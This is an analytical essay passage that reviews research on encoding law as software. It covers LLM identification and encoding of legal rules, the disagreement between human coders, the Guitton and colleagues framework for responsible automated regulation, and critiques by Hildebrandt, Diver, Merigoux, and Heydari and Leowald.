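An F1 score requires correct answers to compare with. The 2024 article did not compute one because no single source of truth existed for open texture. The new study, a year later, used the annotators' assessments as the correct answers, but the annotators again agreed poorly with one another. They also judged terms a model had already proposed, much as the Maastricht students judged their partners' words in the second round. The score of 0.84 is therefore better evidence that readers find a model's suggestions acceptable than that the model identifies the terms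 an independent lawyer would.

The two main models date from 2023 and were already old when the study appeared in May 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. A newer model may well produce a better list, but the annotators would still disagree about what belongs on it.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on encoding itself. The models translated complaint-handling rules from an Australian telecommunications code into a logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions in which one rule can defeat another. Using models could save time, since an experienced person encodes only four or five pages a day. The researchers report promising agreement with expert encodings, but also errors, such as joining conditions with "and" where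 the law had "or", and output that varied even with the settings fixed.

They scored each encoding on six criteria, including completeness, the right preconditions and sensible names for conditions. None of the six asks whether a term is vague. Their prompt, for example, tells the model to represent an urgent complaint as two conditions:

```
complaint(X), urgent(X)
```

This may be good logic, but "urgent" is on the Maastricht students' list of open-textured words. Unless the code defines it elsewhere, a person still has to decide whether a complaint is urgent. A model can therefore encode a clause correctly and still leave it vague, which is sometimes the best choice.

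### Three coders and one statute

People who agree on which words are difficult may still encode them differently. In the Australian copyright experiment, three experienced coders wrote quite different rules even after agreeing on the key terms. Only 10 to 30% of the rules corresponded fully, and 26 to 53% corresponded in meaning.

These figures don't show how often the three programs would give a user different answers, because two coders can divide a statute into rules differently and still reach the same result in most cases. But the programs correspond so little, even in meaning, that a single official encoding should be treated as one of several versions competent people might have written, rather than as a reproduction of the statute.

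A government could commission two independent encodings, run both on the same test cases and have lawyers examine every case where the answers differ. At four or five pages a day, encoding a 50-page act a second time would take one person two to three weeks. That's little work for a program that will be used to decide thousands of claims. The comparison would still miss any mistake that both encodings share.

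### Thirteen issues and a suitable gap

In *Responsible automatically processable regulation*, Guitton and colleagues offer project teams a way to handle such disagreements, along with other problems. They reworked the earlier list of risks into 13 types of issue, each with questions, an example and a suggested remedy. They want teams to use the questions while planning a project and again at regular intervals after launch. They also ask teams to publish which problems they found this way and which they missed.

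Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and Mayer use the "suitable gap" for overtaking as their example of a vague term. Several people with different roles in the project first mark the vague passages and write down their own interpretations, without consulting each other. Suppose an engineer and a lawyer do this for an automated car that is 5 metres long and travels at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second. Once the car has pulled in, the engineer wants two seconds of travel between it and the vehicle in front, and one second between it and the vehicle behind. The gap must then be 50 + 25 + 5 = 80 metres. The lawyer wants two seconds both in front and behind, which requires a gap of 105 metres.

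The team then tries to agree on a common reading and writes it in a controlled language, a restricted form of English that lawyers can read and that is easier to turn into code. For example, they might write, "If the gap is at least 105 metres, the car may overtake." Controlled language removes ambiguity from the sentence, but it doesn't help anyone choose the number. If the engineer and the lawyer can't agree, the authors want the team to record the disagreement and build both readings into the system, so that the program can compare them in each situation. At 120 metres both readings allow overtaking, at 60 metres both forbid it, and at 90 metres they conflict.

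When the uncertainty passes a set threshold, the system can refer the decision to a person. This would work well for a benefits claim, which can wait until a clerk has read the file. A driver at 90 km/h has no time to decide what a rule means, so the car needs a safe default, such as staying in its lane. The authors concede that a vague term like this may make a project impossible, so they want teams to discuss it early.

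Asking people to write down their readings separately is the strongest part of the procedure. The students' low agreement in the first round suggests that colleagues will notice different words, and the team would lose that information if everyone started from a shared draft. Building every reading into the program is less practical. Three terms with two readings each produce eight versions, and ten such terms produce 1,024, so a team would have to do this only for the few terms that change the outcome.

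Other remedies depend on people outside the project. The authors want users to have the same software that officials use for real decisions, instead of a separate simulation. The Mes Aides team would have welcomed that, but the benefits office refused to share its code. A government would have to require public bodies to publish code, appoint an ombudsman to check that they do, and subsidize tools for people who can't afford them. The proposals are reasonable, but a developer who answers "no" to the corresponding questions can do little about it.

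### Override switches and delayed decisions

The authors propose an override so that people can still break a rule in an emergency. A car that stops at every red light by itself could have a physical switch that lets the driver go through, but the driver would have to accept responsibility for using it, much as breaking the seal on a product voids the warranty. The framework also includes the question of whether the system records each override and the reason for it.

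This is better than a car that nobody can overrule, and a court could use the record to judge the emergency afterwards. But the switch would also work for a driver who is late for a meeting, and other people at the junction would share the risk. The seal deters misuse only if someone checks it. The record may also deter people with good reasons to use the switch, since it creates evidence against them.

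An override also helps only the person who controls it. A driver can press a switch in the car, but someone refused a benefit can't override the office's system. Even officials who have the power to intervene may not use it. In another of the authors' examples, clerks in an imagined small-claims court must click "Accept" before the system rejects a lawsuit. They can't see its reasoning, but they trust it and approve nearly everything, including many wrong rejections. Giving the clerks reasons and time to read them would help more than adding another button.

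The second debatable remedy is to delay decisions on purpose. The authors imagine a robot judge that awards custody of a child within seconds of hearing the divorcing parents. Such speed could shock the parents and make them doubt that anyone had considered their case carefully. The authors therefore suggest delaying the answer for a period that depends on the context or that the user chooses.

They offer no evidence that waiting would help, and describe the effects of instant legal decisions as highly uncertain. A delay could also mislead people by suggesting deliberation that never happened. It would harm a family waiting for housing benefit. Letting the parents choose when to open the decision, and telling them that a machine reached it in seconds, would avoid most of these problems. A pause would be worth more if a human judge used it to review the case, but then the system would no longer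 be deciding alone.

### Testing the framework

When Guitton and colleagues published the framework in March 2024, they had presented it to experts in a workshop and planned three further stages of testing. Participants would first give examples of projects that respected or violated each principle. Others would then evaluate one project against one issue. Finally, participants would use the framework to design a way to encode an existing statute.

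Only the last of these tasks bears directly on whether guidance improves design. People often improve a plan just by looking at it again, so if participants draft a design, read the framework and then revise, the extra time could explain any improvement. The study would therefore need a group that revised its designs for just as long without a framework. Comparing two frameworks wouldn't be enough, since both groups would get the same chance to revise. The study would also need judges who didn't know which group produced each design.

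## How does the work stand among supporters and critics of computational law?

Few other researchers have taken up the work so far. Crossref, which counts citations in the reference lists publishers send it, recorded eight citations of *Mapping the Issues of Automated Legal Systems* by May 2026 and four of *Responsible automatically processable regulation* by April 2026. The true numbers are probably higher, because Crossref misses many references in books, reports and legal footnotes. But its counts also include self-citations, such as those in the guidance that Guitton, Mayer and colleagues based on the two 2022 papers. Reviews of the 2025 book are hard to find.

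The low uptake matters most for the typology, because Guitton and colleagues can't make different groups' projects comparable unless those groups use it. There is little sign that they do yet, and the term APR has not replaced competing terms. The OECD's *Consultation on the Digital Provision of Law* (2026), for example, uses "law as code".

Four other positions in the field bear on the three authors' claims, but none is a reply to them. Mireille Hildebrandt's 2023 position paper, Denis Merigoux's paper for the same conference and a 2026 article on formally verified law don't cite the three authors. Laurence Diver does, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, a chapter of the 2024 COHUBICOL study by Pauline McBride and Diver. He cites *Pervasive Computational Law*, a 2023 article by Guitton and others, in a footnote to the remark that software with no grasp of meaning can still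 help people write better legislation. Diver does not discuss the three authors' typology or their list of risks. Merigoux recommends COHUBICOL's typology, which also dates from 2022, rather than theirs.

### Does computational law have a future?

Hildebrandt (2023), in *Introductory Address*, concludes that computational law has no future in constitutional democracies. Her definition of the term is much narrower than that of Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and Mayer, so she is not rejecting everything they study. She reserves it for cases where the output of a computer system itself has legal effect, such as a statute enacted as code or a prediction that decides a lawsuit. Her definition excludes search engines for case law and programs that help a court prioritize its backlog, because a person still makes the decision.

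By Hildebrandt's test, most of the projects in the typology are not computational law. Mes Aides only estimated benefits, and Victor helps Brazil's Supreme Court choose among appeals. The reported Estonian project to settle small claims by software would qualify if its rulings were binding. The authors' mediation scores for Mes Aides and the Estonian project are fairly close, but Hildebrandt's test separates them by whether their results are binding, which is the difference that matters most to someone who loses a case.

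Hildebrandt bases her argument on the separation of powers. If a legislature could write a rule that executed itself, it would also decide what the rule meant in every case, and so judge its own work. An independent court prevents this by interpreting the rule after the legislature has written it. Hildebrandt therefore regards the gap between a rule and its application as a protection, while many advocates of automation want to close it. She adds that applying law takes judgement, which she considers incomputable. People can still make legal matters computable in different ways, and the way they choose affects the result.

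Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and Mayer would accept much of Hildebrandt's argument. They make the same point about choices in encoding, and they share her concern that code is frozen at the moment someone writes it. But they ask how much risk each project carries, while she looks for a line that democracies should not cross.

The "no future" claim is doubtful as a prediction, and Hildebrandt offers only a guess that most Western jurisdictions reject computational law. Diver describes how the Dutch tax authority already executes tax rules automatically. If no official reads the resulting tax bill, it seems to have legal effect until the taxpayer challenges it. The claim is stronger as a demand that courts must always be able to overrule the software, and Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and Mayer demand much the same thing in their proposals on contestability.

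Hildebrandt also thinks that the less dramatic uses could remake the law. For example, when a court moves some cases up the queue, others wait longer, and officials may defer to a program that only advises them. Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and Mayer reach a similar conclusion when they deny that errors in simulations are harmless.

Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, examine a stronger form of control, in which software makes a violation impossible, as in their example of a golf cart that satellite positioning keeps on a set path. They criticize the theorists Hildebrandt, Roger Brownsword and William Lucy for exaggerating how new such control is, and they expect law and code to operate side by side. In their account, a rule guides people as a norm only if they can break it. This gives the three authors' override switch a second justification, because the switch leaves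 the driver with a rule to follow instead of a barrier.

### Rules as Code, stage by stage

COHUBICOL's typology sorts legal technologies by how they might influence legal effect, and Diver applies the same idea to Rules as Code in three stages.

The first stage covers machine-readable law, such as the text on the British government's legislation website. The wording doesn't change, so people can argue about its meaning as before. At the second stage, software checks a draft for logical faults, such as a reference to a provision that doesn't exist. Parliament still enacts ordinary text, which is probably better for having been checked. The third stage covers executable code. In its most radical form, the code is the official law and the public reads a text generated from it.

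Diver welcomes much of the first two stages but argues that coded rules should never have legal effect. Suppose a parliament enacts a benefits law as code, and a family's case falls into a gap. A judge fills the gap with a written judgment, which someone must then add to the program. If a ministry programmer does so, the ministry decides what the judgment means. The family can go back to court, but the court will again answer in words that a programmer has to interpret.

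Ordinary law has a milder version of this problem, since officials also interpret judgments when they apply them. But a programmer's mistake affects everyone at once, rather than only the cases one clerk handles. The argument therefore supports a rule that the text must prevail over the code whenever they conflict, but it doesn't quite show that code could never have legal effect subject to that rule.

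The two typologies measure different things, so a project team would learn more from using both. If New Zealand's rebate office began to treat the Rates Rebate calculator's answers as binding, the project would move far along Diver's spectrum, but its mediation score would stay the same because the law, the code and the data would not have changed. Mes Aides never had legal effect, so COHUBICOL's approach gives little warning of the dispute inside the administration that preceded its closure. The authors' factor "potential for divergence of interests" does give warning of such a dispute.

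Diver also gives a better example than the Post Office scandal of the risks the authors describe, because it involves software that encodes law. The Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, studied the digital system for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. It found that the rules coded into the system differed from the legislation. The software also prevented staff from accepting some claims early where fairness called for it. In the authors' categories, these are failures of representativeness and balance. According to the charity, more careful design could have avoided some of them, which supports the authors' decision to write guidance instead of opposing such projects outright.

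The sharpest conflict is over the controlled language in which the authors want teams to record an agreed reading. Diver warns that code resembling ordinary prose can mislead people into treating it as the law itself, and may tempt policymakers to drop ideas that the language can't express. Diver suggests that coded rules should look technical so that nobody mistakes them for a statute.

The authors' best reply is that they intend controlled language for the project team. A lawyer who can't read the program can't catch its mistakes, and Diver accepts that readable code lets legal experts check whether a program behaves as they expect. The team could use controlled language internally and show the public the statute with a clear notice that the program's answer is one interpretation. That would address the first worry but not the second, because a team that gets used to a restricted language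 may start to prefer policies that fit it.

### Is legal complexity an information problem?

Merigoux, who criticizes the field in *Scoping AI & Law Projects*, also builds tools for it. Merigoux works at Inria, a French research institute for computer science, and helped create Catala, a programming language in which each piece of code sits beside the passage of law it encodes.

In a 2015 paper, Michael Genesereth of Stanford argued that complex laws reduce compliance and trust, and that technology can help to the extent that these are information problems. He imagined a walker in the Maine woods whose phone identifies an orchid and warns that picking it is illegal. Merigoux objects that Genesereth proposed a technical solution without first asking how lawyers and the people they serve already cope with complexity. Better information won't end a dispute when a regulator has left a rule vague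 on purpose and each party chooses the reading that suits it.

The objection is right about vague rules but doesn't explain all legal complexity. A family that doesn't know a benefit exists lacks information, which a calculator can provide. The three authors' accessibility projects mostly address this kind of problem. The authors share some of Merigoux's doubts about efficiency projects, since they ask whether legal work needs to be faster at all.

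Merigoux's main complaint is that researchers keep trying to build one model of a law to serve every purpose. Such a model is of little use if it leaves out the difficult parts of the law, but including them makes it too complicated to run or maintain. One demonstration project to check GDPR compliance needed about a dozen separate software tools.

Merigoux gives three further reasons for a narrower scope. A general model is unlikely to be precise enough for any demanding use, because details such as rounding and missing data change the answer. Nobody can properly evaluate a tool that has no defined task. And a team has to invest heavily before it learns whether the approach works.

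Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and Mayer's definition holds up well on this point because it requires encoding for a specific purpose. The OECD is moving in a riskier direction by consulting on a shared reference framework. It complains that agencies and vendors each translate the same law separately, which duplicates work and produces inconsistent systems. Mes Aides shows that the duplication is real. But if every agency relied on one encoding, a mistaken reading would affect them all, and Merigoux's argument suggests that the shared version might suit none of them well.

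Merigoux also objects to Rules as Code teams that bring lawmakers, administrators and the people subject to a law together to draft it in text and code. Separate institutions exist partly because these groups want different things, and Merigoux thinks the method ignores such conflicts. The objection is relevant to the three authors, who recommend that lawyers and programmers work together and treat New Zealand as a success. Their best answer is the divergence dimension, which requires a team to look for these conflicts. The objection is weaker where a team encodes an existing Act, as the Rates Rebate lab did, or where parliament still debates and votes on the text. It is stronger where officials settle the substance in a workshop and parliament merely approves it.

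Merigoux wants applied research to show that a tool performs better than the alternatives or that people adopt it. The authors' framework has yet to meet that standard, since they had not run their planned tests when they published it.

### Can a machine check legal reasoning?

Heydari and Leowald (2026) take the most optimistic of the four positions in *Closing the Loop*. They propose having a language model translate law into an extended version of Catala, then having a small, separate program check the result. The checker doesn't use a language model, so it rejects plausible but invalid steps.

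They promise two levels of assurance. For questions with a definite answer, such as deadlines and tax calculations, the checker proves that the answer follows from the encoded rules. For questions that need judgement, it confirms only that the argument covers every required step in a valid order. For example, it can check that a lawyer has considered whether an activity is "economic in nature", but it can't determine whether it is.

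Catala suits this task because statutes tend to state a general rule and then add exceptions. The program handles them as follows:

```
exactly one exception applies           -> use that exception
two or more exceptions apply            -> report a conflict
no exception, general rule applies      -> use the general rule
no exception, general rule doesn't      -> report a gap
```

A reported conflict or gap shows the team where the encoded law gives no single answer. The method has already proved useful in France, where work with Catala exposed a bug in the official software for family benefits.

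Heydari and Leowald concede that the checker can't verify whether the encoding matches the law, and one of their examples shows how easily it might not. In their summary of the German rules on deadlines, a period ends on the day corresponding to "the day preceding the trigger". Suppose a letter arrives on 10 May and starts a one-month period. Under the German Civil Code, the period ends on 10 June, but an encoder who took "trigger" to mean the letter's arrival would get 9 June. Heydari and Leowald want the checker to prove, among other properties, that the deadline doesn't fall before the trigger and that moving it off a weekend never makes it earlier. The correct program and the mistaken one would both pass those two checks, even though the mistaken one gives the client a day less.

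They would catch such errors by testing the code against worked examples from legal commentaries. That should work for deadlines, which commentaries cover thoroughly, but it is harder elsewhere because a test needs an answer from outside the program. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* describes a system for French tax law that passes all 476 usable tests from the tax administration for 2018. This shows that the program agrees with the administration, which could itself be wrong. Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and Mayer advise having several people write down their readings separately, which would help here because it can reveal a doubtful reading before anyone writes a test.

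The deeper disagreement is about how much law has definite answers. Heydari and Leowald argue that each precedent leaves fewer questions open. If a court has held that a moped is a "vehicle" because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, a later court must treat a fast motor scooter the same way. Whether an ambulance is a vehicle would still be open, because no court has weighed its emergency function. Heydari and Leowald expect a machine to be able to check more of the law as such decisions accumulate.

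The lever model of Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and Mayer allows movement in both directions, which seems closer to how law works. The pregnant driver in Texas, for example, relied on the US Supreme Court's reversal of *Roe v. Wade*. In another example, from a footnote by Heydari and Leowald, a US appeals court thought precedent had settled that a certain dredge was not a "vessel", but the Supreme Court then ruled that it was.

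But the Maastricht students' results don't refute Heydari and Leowald's claim that most legal practice is determinate. The students counted clauses, but the claim is about cases, and a clause containing a vague word can still give a clear answer in nearly every case. To test the claim, researchers would need to ask lawyers, working separately, whether each case in a sample of real cases has only one defensible answer. Heydari and Leowald have not done this, nor have they compared their design with existing legal AI systems.
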